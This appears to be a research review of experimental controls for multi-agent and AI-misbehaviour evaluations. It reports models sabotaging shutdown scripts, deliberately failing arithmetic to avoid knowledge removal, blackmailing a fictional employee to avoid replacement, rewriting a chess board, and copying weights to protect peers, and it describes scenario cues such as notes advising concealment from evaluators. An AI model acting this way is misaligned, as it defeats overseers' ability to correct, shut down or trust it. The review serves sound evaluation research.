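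The tested model has to find an identifier by following a chain of three facts scattered through about 500 tokens of system log. In every condition, a wrong identifier appears near the start of the prompt, presented as an unverified guess. The conditions differ in how many named AI models (zero, one, two, three or five) the prompt says will audit the answer and correct any errors, though none of these auditors ever runs. When there are at least two, the prompt adds that they have already agreed unanimously on the wrong identifier.

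The study tested three models on 300 tasks, each with 25 line-ups of auditors, for 22,500 interactions in total. The tasks used text from three benchmarks as background. An answer was correct if it contained the right identifier and did not conclude with the wrong one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Background text | No auditors | One | Two, in agreement | Five, in agreement |
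|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GAIA | 100 | 96 | 43 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench | 100 | 97 | 23 | 37 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multi-Challenge | 98 | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 97 | 95 | 59 | 76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 83 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-Challenge | 87 | 83 | 59 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GAIA, SWE-bench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Multi-Challenge | 52 | 51 | 50 | 51 |

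The large drops for GPT-5.4 and Gemini look more like conformity than diffusion of responsibility. If the models had been less careful because someone else would check their work, one auditor should have lowered accuracy. Adding one changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine comparisons. Most of the drop came with the second auditor, which is also when the prompt first includes a claim of agreement on a wrong answer. The design therefore can't separate the effect of a second auditor from the effect of that claim. Telling the model that one auditor had endorsed the wrong identifier, or that two auditors had not yet looked at it, would separate them.

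The exception is GPT-5.4 on Multi-Challenge, where a single auditor with no stated opinion reduced accuracy from 98 to 25 per cent. The model adopted the wrong identifier in only 7 per cent of these cases. Shehata and Li describe the rest as disengagement from the task, which fits diffusion better. The drop occurred with one model on one type of background text, so it may equally reflect how that model responds to a particular prompt.

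More auditors should also have made things worse. Shehata and Li propose that the probability S of a model standing by its own reasoning decays as

S = S₀ e^(−(H/γ)L),

where S₀ is its value without auditors, H the difficulty of the task, γ the model's resilience, and L the social load, a sum to which every auditor adds a positive amount. Yet accuracy was higher with five auditors than with two in five of the six comparisons for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. They reply that the mix of auditors changed along with the number. That is a fair objection, but some of their line-ups avoid it. On GAIA, going from three to five identical auditors changed GPT-5.4's accuracy from 53 to 43 per cent when all were Claude, from 73 to 62 when all were GPT and from 70 to 77 when all were Gemini. With 100 tasks in each line-up, any of these differences could be chance.

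Longer context is unlikely to cause the drops, because naming five auditors takes at least as much text as naming two and usually did less harm. Task difficulty alone cannot explain them either, since GPT-5.4 nearly always solved the same tasks, with the same wrong identifier, when the prompt mentioned no auditors. Difficulty may still make a model more willing to defer.

The identity of the supposed auditors affected GPT-5.4's accuracy. With five auditors on GAIA, it was right in 77 per cent of tasks when all were Gemini and in 43 per cent when all were Claude. The tasks, the number of auditors and their claim were the same, so this is a good example of changing only the source of a message. The effect also depended on the benchmark, since GPT-5.4 did worse with five Claude auditors than with five copies of itself on GAIA, but better on SWE-bench.

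The experiment used only AI models as sources, so it doesn't show whether a claim has to come from another agent to be persuasive. A message such as "An automated check confirmed this identifier" might work just as well. A panel's unanimous agreement would normally be evidence, so believing it isn't obviously laziness. In the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.4 still cited much of the evidence in its reasoning when it faced two auditors (3.40 on a five-point scale, down from 4.94), so it had not simply stopped working on the task.

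Shehata and Li argue that a declared opinion is a fair substitute for a real auditor's, because both would reach the model as text. This is true for testing how the model reacts, but it doesn't show how often real auditors would agree on the wrong answer. In the condition without auditors, no model adopted the wrong identifier more than 2 per cent of the time. If two auditors each made this error independently in 2 per cent of tasks, both would make it in 4 tasks in 10,000 (0.02²). Errors in real teams may be correlated, so the true figure could be much higher, but the experiment doesn't measure it.

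### One coder against a team of nine

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested diffusion of responsibility by running agents on programming tasks. In the single-agent condition, one coder receives a whole task. In the team condition, a manager splits the task into eight modules and gives each to a different coder. All nine agents use the same model and share a workspace, but the coders can't message one another.

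One task is to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal is to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal is to keep the average cost at or below $1,000. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27 people, at an average cost of

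(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100 = $1,445.

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14, so the agents must sacrifice at least one goal. In the second task, a program recommends 50 news articles, and the most popular ones are mostly misinformation. The safety scores are the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that are not misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team scored than the single agent. The median number of runs per condition was about 30.

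| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The model with the largest gap on one task had the smallest gap on the other, so results on one task would not have predicted results on the other.

To look for the mechanism, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and mark whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. They then used a mediation analysis, which measures how much of a gap disappears once a regression accounts for such intermediate steps. Averaged over the models, the sepsis gap was 0.241 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.184 after accounting for testing, to 0.168 after adding discovery and to 0.039 after adding attempted fixes. The three steps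 thus accounted for

(0.241 − 0.039)/0.241 = 84 per cent

of it. On the news task they accounted for only 16 per cent, and that share was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the 84 per cent is not a causal estimate, because they did not control which runs included testing or fixes. Something else, such as a well-organised codebase, could make both fixes and good results more likely. The annotating model was also given each run's final score. It had to quote evidence for every mark, but a low score could still affect what it searched for.

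Deliberately assigning responsibility gives stronger evidence. In one version of the team, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change any file. This raised the sepsis score by 0.264 on average, slightly more than the original gap, though the effect varied across models. In another version, every coder was told that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem they saw. This did not reliably close the gap. Diffusion of responsibility predicts that a duty will be less effective when all eight coders share it than when one holds it.

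But the safety lead also has a different job, which is to check the complete program. An ordinary coder may finish a module before the other seven modules are written, when there is no complete program to test. To separate the effect of responsibility from the effect of timing, an experimenter could have all eight coders return once the program is assembled, and tell either one or all of them that they are responsible.

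Conformity among coders is unlikely to explain the original gap, because they received no messages from one another. Longer context is also unlikely to explain it, because each coder has to keep track of only part of the work. The coders may instead have been obeying the manager. A coder who receives one module and works only on that module is following instructions, and in Kanchi's pipeline environment staying within one's assignment was the correct behaviour.

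Missing information is harder to rule out as a cause. The lone coder gets the original task description, while the team's coders get the manager's version of their part. When the manager wrote a safety document and shared it with every coder, the sepsis score rose by 0.152. Testing, discovery and fixes explained only 6 per cent of that gain. Srinivasan and colleagues think the document made coders more cautious, but it may also have given them information they lacked.

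Plain difficulty could also explain the failure, because eight modules by eight authors are harder to fit together than one coder's program. A faulty connection that discharged every patient would score 0 on safety and the maximum on savings, and so would a decision to put money first, so the two scores can't be used to tell them apart. Srinivasan and colleagues excluded runs that failed or timed out, but a program with this kind of bug can still run to the end.

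The study also tests only one agent and nine agents on these tasks, so it doesn't show how the gap depends on group size. A useful extra condition would have a single agent write the eight modules one after another, each from the manager's instructions and with a fresh context. If the gap persisted, dividing the work would be enough to cause it, even if no agent believed that someone else was responsible.

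### Holding information fixed while the structure changes

Comparisons between different kinds of team face the same problem. If one team has more tools or sees more documents, its better result may come from the extra information rather than from better coordination. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to remove this confound. They built on an argument by Ao and colleagues that a performance gap cannot be credited to coordination if the teams also have different information.

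Every agent used Claude Opus 4.6, and each team forecast the same 100 yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, all resolved after the model's training data ended. All agents had the same tools, which supplied question details and past prices, and none could search the web. Their prompts differed only in a paragraph describing the agent's role, and each reply was limited to 1,500 tokens.

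Five structures received this treatment. In the independent ensemble, three agents answer separately and a program averages their forecasts. In the debate, they read and criticise one another's answers. In consensus alignment, they revise their answers until they nearly agree or have completed three rounds. The fourth structure is a pipeline of a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster. In the fifth, an orchestrator divides the question among specialists.

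The outcome measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

| Structure | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Independent ensemble | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
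| Consensus alignment | 0.181 | 15,113 |

No team beat the market's prices, which scored 0.152. The differences between the teams are also uncertain. In paired tests, the smallest p-value was 0.075, above the threshold of 0.005 needed for ten comparisons. Resampling the questions gave 95 per cent intervals that excluded zero for three of the pairs involving consensus alignment, but the 99 per cent intervals for those pairs all included zero.

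To see what kind of error each structure made, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the score into three parts:

Brier = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and was 0.249 for every team. Calibration error is the mismatch between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. For consensus alignment, the sum is 0.249 + 0.026 − 0.094 = 0.181, with the lowest resolution of the five structures. The researchers had predicted low resolution because forced agreement removes useful differences of opinion. On one question, about an Oscar nomination that did happen, the other four structures gave probabilities between 0.83 and 0.87, while consensus alignment gave 0.35. However, the decomposition is too imprecise to confirm the prediction because each probability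 band has only about ten questions.

The method equalises information but not compute. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the ensemble, so its slightly better score may reflect extra processing. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov argue that token use is part of a structure, and that equalising it would cut some structures short or pad others. This is reasonable for deciding which team to deploy, but the extra tokens confound a claim about interaction. The paper is also inconsistent about its token limit. It describes a safety cut-off of 12,000 tokens per question that no team reached, but all five averages exceed 12,000.

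The comparison between the ensemble and consensus alignment comes closest to a controlled test of interaction. Both use three copies of the same model, with the same tools and almost the same number of tokens, but only the consensus agents have to reach agreement. The agents that never communicate score better by 0.022. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that a follow-up with about 500 questions would probably detect a true difference of that size at the corrected threshold. They included no condition in which one agent answers once, so even a clear result would show only that the way these agents interacted made their forecasts worse than separate answers. It would not show whether either team was better than a lone forecaster.

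## Ruling out misread instructions, hints and recognition of the test

The controls in the last section change facts about the other agents, but a model can also misbehave because its instructions are unclear, because something in the environment suggests the bad action, or because it recognises a test and plays along. Any of these can produce the same log as a real inclination to disobey or deceive.

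The usual control is a prompt counterfactual, which is an ablation applied to the text that the model reads.

| Rival explanation | Definition | Control | Result that counts against the original claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instructions | A reasonable reader could think the instructions allow or require the behaviour | State which instruction takes priority | The behaviour disappears |
| Hint | The environment suggests the action, or a reason for it, without ordering it | Remove the suggestion and keep the facts | The behaviour becomes much rarer |
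| Recognition | The model treats the scenario as a test, a puzzle or a known experiment | Name the test in one condition and disguise it in another | The behaviour appears only when the model can recognise the test |

Most of the evidence comes from agents tested alone. This includes the studies of deliberate failure and shutdown below, so their results don't measure how teams behave. Researchers can make the same edits to messages between agents.

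### Failing arithmetic on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In the study that introduced the term, the prompt told models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and they did. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) points out that this result can't be distinguished from ordinary obedience. The paper compares research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, which relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions.

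Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, studied a version in which nobody orders the model to fail. The user says that they are testing the model and asks it to read a documentation file before answering. According to the file, a model that scores above 50 per cent on arithmetic will not be deployed and will have its knowledge of arithmetic removed. DeepSeek R1 can score close to 100 per cent on these questions, but it scored 50 per cent or less in 59.3 per cent of runs. (The caption of their chart gives 60.5 per cent. They don't explain the difference, which is too small to matter here.)

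R1's reasoning suggested that this behavior, which looks like self-preservation, was an attempt to do what the user wanted. The model often quoted the user's sentence "We want to determine whether you can be deployed", combined it with the rule that high scorers would not be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

Kroiz and colleagues tested this reading with two edits. Both removed the phrase about deployment and made the documentation longer. The first also added a comment above the rule, telling models to ignore it because it was for developers only. The second moved the rule into a list of past changes at the bottom of the file, with a note that the developers had removed it to hide it from models but the policy still applied. R1's rate of low scores dropped to 6.5 per cent with the first edit and 4.2 per cent with the second, close to its rate when it had every reason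 to do well. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 31.6 per cent to 0.

Kroiz and colleagues conclude that the sandbagging was "entirely an artifact of confusion about user intent". Their edits don't quite support "entirely".

### A clarification needs a matched edit

Each edit changed at least three things, and each change could lower the rate for a different reason. A longer file makes the rule easier to overlook. A comment that tells models to ignore the rule is close to an order. The second version's note about a passage that models were not supposed to see might make a suspicious model suspect a trap. A model trying to get deployed might also score well if it missed the rule, obeyed the comment or suspected a trap.

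The cheapest missing condition would delete the user's phrase about deployment and leave the documentation alone. A fuller test needs a matched edit, which has the same length, position and emphasis as the clarification but leaves the meaning as it was. Here it could be a developers-only comment about the file format. Let r_o be the rate of low scores with the original text, r_m the rate with the matched edit and r_c the rate with the clarification. Then

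r_o − r_c = (r_o − r_m) + (r_m − r_c).

The first bracket measures the effect of extra text and emphasis alone, and the second measures what the clarified meaning adds. Suppose the original rate is 60 per cent and the clarified rate is 5. If the matched edit gives 50 per cent, the meaning accounts for 45 of the 55 points. If it gives 10 per cent, the meaning accounts for only 5, and any long comment would have worked nearly as well. No wording is perfectly neutral, so it's safer to write several matched edits and check whether they give similar rates.

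The matched edit still can't separate a clarification from an order, because telling a model what the user wants is partly telling it what to do. An experimenter could instead state outright that the user wants a high score and that a high score will lead to retraining. A model that then answered correctly might still prefer to be deployed, but not strongly enough to disobey. Kroiz and colleagues make a similar point when they write that R1 and o3 don't care enough about these particular consequences to underperform. That is a more modest claim than saying the model was only confused, and the difference is central to the argument about shutdown.

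### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, an organisation that demonstrates risks from AI, agents in virtual environments solved simple maths problems and learned partway through that their computer was about to shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of the first 100 runs. Some OpenAI models did so even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown.

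Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) rebuilt the task, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model has to keep requesting problems until none are left, then submit all its answers together. After the third request, it learns that the next request will shut the machine down. If it obeys, it can't submit anything. Each condition had 1,000 episodes.

| What the model was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
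|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down only after submitting its answers, with the original instructions | 100% |

The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 episodes. This check was useful because the researchers had adjusted the wording while watching Gemini and might have found a prompt that worked only on that model.

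Gemini complied in 7 per cent of episodes, but any action except requesting the next problem at once counted as non-compliance, including trying to save its work, so the other 93 per cent were not necessarily all sabotage. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied when the prompt told it to allow the shutdown. The clarifying edit also did more than set the priority. It told the model to keep requesting problems, because Gemini had sometimes stopped doing anything in the belief that this was how to accept a shutdown.

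The last condition avoids the worry about emphasis because it keeps the original instructions and changes only the timing of the shutdown. The result is evidence against a general urge to survive, which would still operate after the maths was finished. Models might still resist shutdown in order to finish a task, which this condition can't test because the task is already done.

Palisade had already tested clearer instructions and did not get the same result. One version of its prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction", and OpenAI's models still often disabled the shutdown script. A milder version told the model to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished, and codex-mini prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs. Resistance became more common when the instruction was moved to the system prompt, which OpenAI trains its models to rank above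 the user's messages. A Palisade researcher later cited these results as evidence against the ambiguity explanation, and added that making the maths problems harder had almost no effect, although Gemini's reasoning had mentioned how easy they were.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. The researchers took this as more evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording and that the environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival. Palisade's point still holds, because an instruction that puts shutdown above every other instruction is unambiguous by the table's definition, and a model that disobeys it has not merely misread an unclear request. But disobedience doesn't establish a wish to survive, since training that rewards finished tasks could also produce it.

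Palisade and Google DeepMind also tested whether threatening the model changed its behaviour, with different results. Palisade added a warning that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, and every model it tested resisted more often. Google DeepMind's threat to wipe and replace the model had no effect. These results are compatible because Google DeepMind added its threat only to the prompt that already produced perfect compliance. A threat might be too weak to matter unless the instructions leave some room for interpretation, just as competition mattered in Kanchi's experiment only when the prompt listed the action. A factorial experiment could test this by varying clarity and threat, with two levels of each, in one environment and with one detector. It would also need a matched warning about some other loss, because Palisade's warning is dramatic enough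 to suggest a story about a machine fighting for its life. Palisade acknowledges that the scenario is unrealistic and that models probably recognise it as fiction.

Part of the disagreement is about which claim the experiments are meant to test. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one reader argued that an agent that resists shutdown to finish its work is already following the reasoning that worries people, even without a survival drive, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Explicit instructions may outweigh that reasoning in one case, the reader added, but nobody can write an instruction for every case. One of the investigators replied that obedience and this narrow goal-seeking explain all the data, so the experiment adds no evidence for a drive that persists across tasks. He also considered a model much safer if a general rule in its prompt could reliably override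 its task.

Both can be right. The clarified prompt counts against the claim that these models value their own survival above clear instructions, but not against the claim that they will obstruct a shutdown to complete a task when nobody has plainly told them not to. The result of an edit can count against a claim only if the claim predicted a different result, so the experimenter should write down the claim before making the edit.

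Summerfield and colleagues suggest changing the story as another control for such conflicts. A model that has to maximise correct answers and also shut itself down can't follow both instructions. The same is true of a model that has to recommend one dessert after learning that another is better. If its choices are equally inconsistent in both cases, the finding is about contradictory instructions, and the word "shutdown" only makes it sound alarming. If it chooses the task more often when the other instruction is to shut down, something about shutdown affects its choice.

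Their critique has limits, because a single transcript can show that a behaviour is possible, though not how common it is, and some of the studies they criticise claim no more than that. They also accept one of the stronger results in this literature, that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a chess program. Clarifying the prompts did not settle the question. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported that an agent controlling a robot resisted shutdown, and in simulated trials explicit instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. The best next test is probably one suggested in a one-week replication published by BlueDot. It would check whether resistance can return after Google DeepMind's clarification without any new ambiguity, for example if the shutdown looks like a system fault.

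### Hints in the environment

A hint can produce the behaviour even when the instructions are clear. Summerfield and colleagues compare this with Clever Hans, an early twentieth-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof. Its trainer was unknowingly cueing it to stop. Trainers of the chimpanzee Nim likewise prompted the signs they hoped to see.

In a well-known experiment, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that an employee plans to replace it and is having an affair. Many models resort to blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues note that the researchers acknowledged in their supplementary material that the scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a review of such cases, reports that blackmail by Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to 18 per cent when Hopman and colleagues removed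 one instruction from the prompt. The instruction asked the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to continue pursuing its goals.

The deleted sentence only directs attention to the model's own goals and whatever threatens them, without mentioning blackmail. The original result is therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed of what Opus 4.1 does unprompted. The remaining 18 per cent still needs an explanation, though it may come from other cues in the story. Replacing the deleted sentence with a matched one about what the situation implies for the company's schedule would show whether the effect depends on the model thinking about its goals or on it stopping to think at all.

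Hints are hard to keep out, as the examples in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* illustrate. From more than 20 environments, Kroiz and colleagues derived five principles:

- the behaviour should have several plausible causes, or none that is obvious
- it should not be what the model's training would lead one to expect
- the user's intent should be clear
- nothing should nudge the model towards the behaviour
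- the scenario should be realistic

The first two make an environment worth investigating, and the other three correspond to the rival explanations in this section.

For the fourth principle, they ask whether the environment supplies both a bad action and a reason for it. One of their environments plainly does. A model has to report on every file in a folder, and one file is a note from a "previous instance" that advises leaving the note out of the report to avoid retraining. But their example of clear user intent also supplies both. In that example, a model taking a maths test finds a note from an earlier session, whose writer had replaced hard questions with trivial ones to keep the model from being used for weapons, had hidden this from the evaluators, and explained why. A model that conceals the tampering may well understand its task, but it has also read an example of concealment and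 a justification for it.

The principles can also conflict. An environment in which a company's email to investors hides the company's role in mass surveillance is realistic and doesn't suggest a response. But when models disclose the secret, their honesty training is the obvious explanation, which leaves little to investigate. *Model Incrimination* (2026) offers six environments for practising this kind of investigation and begins by generating hypotheses about why the model acted as it did.

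Testing many possible cues one at a time is slow and misses their joint effects. The UK AI Security Institute, where Summerfield and colleagues work, built 11 environments in which it could switch 12 factors on and off independently, such as whether a human oversees the model. It ran more than 600,000 evaluations on 23 models with random combinations of these factors. If models delete files equally often with and without monitoring, for instance, monitoring probably has little effect on that decision. Summerfield and colleagues asked for this sort of controlled comparison, but average effects can mislead, as they would have in Kanchi's experiment.

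### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make a model behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it thinks the misbehaviour is part of the test. Kroiz and colleagues gave models a number-guessing task whose source code revealed where the answer was stored, and some models read the answer. A competent examiner would not leave the answer there by accident, so the models may have thought that finding it was the challenge.

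The same thing may have happened in the shutdown experiment. A language model judge, with human checks on a sample, read Gemini's reasoning after the shutdown message. In 33 per cent of non-compliant episodes, Gemini wondered whether the message was part of the real challenge. Among the fewer non-compliant episodes with an advance warning, the figure was 89 per cent. Per 1,000 episodes, this gives

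| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Non-compliant, suspected a puzzle | 307 | 142 |
| Non-compliant, no such suspicion | 623 | 18 |

The warning removed nearly all the non-compliance that came without a suspicion, but only about half of the non-compliance that came with one. So Gemini may have had two reasons to resist, and the warning dealt with only one of them. To show that the suspicion causes resistance, one would also need to know how often Gemini had it in episodes where it complied. If it appears in nearly every compliant episode too, the 89 per cent is not evidence that the suspicion causes resistance. The problem persists in newer models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* summarises work by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often perceives such environments as puzzles.

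Asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test gives limited evidence of whether it recognises when it is being tested itself. Models can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations better than chance, which some researchers call evaluation awareness. Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other people's conversations doesn't show that a model knows its own situation. An image classifier can label scenes as indoor or outdoor with no information about where its own computer is. Experimenters can learn more by changing the signs of a test and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

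*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) varies those signs directly in reruns of classic psychology experiments on language models. In the "named" condition, the system prompt names the experiment, and in the "blind" condition, the same task appears as routine work. The study also compares the textbook version of each task with a version that has the same structure but invented content, which a model is less likely to have seen in training. The released data contain 41,904 trials, although many repeat the same items and are not independent.

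One of the experiments, Solomon Asch's test of conformity, resembles a multi-agent task. Five scripted participants give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of lines, and then the model answers. About a third of people in such experiments conform. In the blind condition, conformity was near zero for all three models. Naming the experiment made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, but it raised conformity in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from 0 to 83.3 per cent.

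The table gives results for gpt-oss-120B, with no assigned personality, in four experiments. In each row, 0 means no effect. Framing is a change in preference for a safe option depending on whether the outcomes are described as gains or losses. Anchoring is the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, where 1 means the model repeats the number. The sunk-cost effect is continuing a bad project because of what one has already spent.

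| Effect | Version of the task | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Textbook | 0 | 0.83 |
| Conformity | Invented | 0 | 0.39 |
| Framing | Textbook | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Framing | Invented | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Anchoring | Textbook | 0 | 0 |
| Anchoring | Invented | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Sunk cost | Both | 0 | 0 |

The model shows conformity and framing effects only when the prompt names the experiment, so these effects are poor evidence of a persistent bias. Anchoring instead depends on whether the model can give the answer without the anchor. When the quantity is invented, the arbitrary number is the only information available, so using it may be reasonable.

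When gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct length and then overrode it, as it might if it recognised Asch's experiment and were acting out the famous result. But it never conformed in the blind version of the textbook task, which is the same experiment without the name. Either it failed to recognise the experiment there, or recognition alone isn't enough. The name may work more like an instruction, since telling participants that they are in a conformity experiment practically tells them to conform. Bose proposes a wrong-label test, which nobody has yet run on these tasks. If the prompt called the line task a study of anchoring and the model stopped conforming, it would be following the label. If it still conformed, any mention of a psychology experiment might be enough to trigger conformity.

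A fifth experiment, on favouring one's own group, shows that recognition can also affect which answers get counted. The model refused 14.4 per cent of the blind textbook trials and 23.8 per cent of the named ones, so the answers left to compare were filtered differently in each condition. The program at first logged these refusals as unreadable output because it didn't recognise curly apostrophes.

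### When the instructions come from another agent

In a team, an agent often receives its instructions through another agent, which may change them. Suppose a user tells a coordinator to keep the building site secure but let deliveries in, and the coordinator tells the site manager only to "keep the site secure". If the site manager then refuses to give the dispatcher the gate code, the detector records this as withholding, even though the site manager followed the only instruction it received.

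To test this, the experimenter can script three versions of the coordinator's message. The first repeats the coordinator's original wording. The second adds a sentence saying that delivery drivers may have the code, and the third instead adds one of the same length saying that drivers must use the east entrance. All three have the same sender, so the sender's authority can't explain a difference in the results. If the refusals stop only when the message mentions permission, the coordinator's summary caused the failure. If they also stop with the entrance sentence, mentioning drivers may have been enough. If they continue in all three versions, a misread instruction becomes an unlikely explanation.

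Hints need different treatment because they often occur naturally in a team. The note from a "previous instance" in the file-reporting task is in effect a message from another agent. Its advice belongs in an experiment testing whether agents follow bad advice from their peers, because it is the suspected cause, but it is a confound if the experiment tests whether an agent decides by itself to hide something. To remove the confound, the experimenter can keep the facts in the message, such as that the operators retrain models that report the file, and delete the recommendation not to report it.

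Agents can also spread suspicion of a test through messages. If one agent tells the others that the scenario looks staged, they may all change their behaviour, including those that would not have noticed on their own. Evaluators therefore need to search both the messages and each agent's reasoning for such remarks. They could measure the effect of these remarks by adding a condition in which a scripted agent voices the suspicion.

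Claims about models that protect one another need all of these controls. Fortune (2026) quotes researchers who found that models deceived people, disabled shutdown and copied model weights "to preserve their peers". Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* treats this as a separate stage beyond a model's protection of itself. If an agent refuses to shut down a peer, the experimenter could first state that the shutdown takes priority over their joint task, with a matched edit for comparison. The experimenter could then remove any text that describes the peer as a colleague or recounts how well the two have worked together, keeping only the fact that it is a model. A disguised version could present the shutdown as routine maintenance among other jobs. Finally, the experimenter could replace the peer with an ordinary database program whose loss would interrupt the same work. If the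 agent protects the database as often as the model, it is protecting the work rather than acting out of loyalty to other models.

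## Seeds, replay and the limits of determinism

Like the earlier controls, replacing a peer model with a database program is informative only if the rest of the episode stays the same, including chance events such as who moves first and which tool calls fail. Researchers often call their set-ups deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The word can describe four different parts of a study.

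| Part of the study | It is deterministic if | How an outside researcher can check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | The same state, action and random numbers always lead to the same next state | Run the released code with scripted agents |
| Detector | The same log always gets the same verdict | Apply the rule to the released logs again |
| Model | The same prompt and settings always give the same text | Send the prompt many times and compare the replies |
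| Published tables | The same logs always give the same numbers | Run the released analysis code |

The model is the hardest part to check for anyone who can reach it only through a provider. Repeated calls can reveal variation, but they can't rule it out or show where in the provider's system it arose. An outsider also can't confirm that the replies in a log came from the model named there. A study can therefore pass the other three checks even if its agents would behave differently in a later run.

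### A repeatable result can be wrong

Liu and colleagues built their tools so that the same state and input always produce the same output, and concluded that any variation between runs comes from the agent. That is right if "agent" includes the provider's servers, which can also add variation.

An environment can also give the same wrong result every time. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh et al., 2026) examines a benchmark in which agents order tests and medication through a hospital record system. The benchmark never carries out the orders, and it reports success for any readable request. When the researchers sent the same order to two addresses on the real record server, the server accepted one and rejected the other. The benchmark reports success for both, so an agent that uses the wrong address never learns of its error.

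A detector can also give the same verdict every time and still miss failures. Kanchi replayed every reported episode from its log, and the detector gave the same verdict each time. The logs are hash-chained, so each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, and a later change to one entry breaks the chain. This protects existing entries, but it couldn't restore the logs of the 50 crashed episodes, which Kanchi's program had deleted. *EAIR* (2026) put a unique marker in each piece of protected information and ran 90 episodes to see whether agents leaked any. A model judge found leaks in 70 episodes. Two perfectly repeatable searches found fewer of these. A search for the exact markers found only 32, because agents often paraphrased, and a search for typical phrases found 64.

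Recalculating the published tables from saved run records checks the arithmetic. Bellibatlu and colleagues released 1,250 run records with full transcripts, along with a program that recalculates each table and reports an error if the result differs from the published one. Such a program would probably have caught the two different response rates that Yadav and colleagues printed for the same o3-mini runs.

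Even this check can fail for trivial reasons. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran another team's analysis and matched four of its six tables exactly, but the other two differed by about 10⁻¹⁵. The researchers wrongly believed that the analysis used random numbers without a seed, so they relaxed their criterion for a match. The cause was that they had used a version of Python that the software didn't support. With a supported version, all six tables matched.

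### Why temperature 0 does not fix the reply

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each possible next token i a score y_i, and a setting called the temperature, T, controls how the scores become probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i/T) / Σ_j e^(y_j/T).

A lower temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so the program picks the top-scoring token instead, which is called greedy decoding. This involves no random draw, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

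Setting the temperature to 0 and fixing the seed often doesn't make a model's output repeatable. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks with both settings. Accuracy on the same task differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it never produced the same text all ten times. Llama-3-8B gave repeatable results on the researchers' own hardware without any speed optimisations, so they suspected that the providers' optimisations caused the variation.

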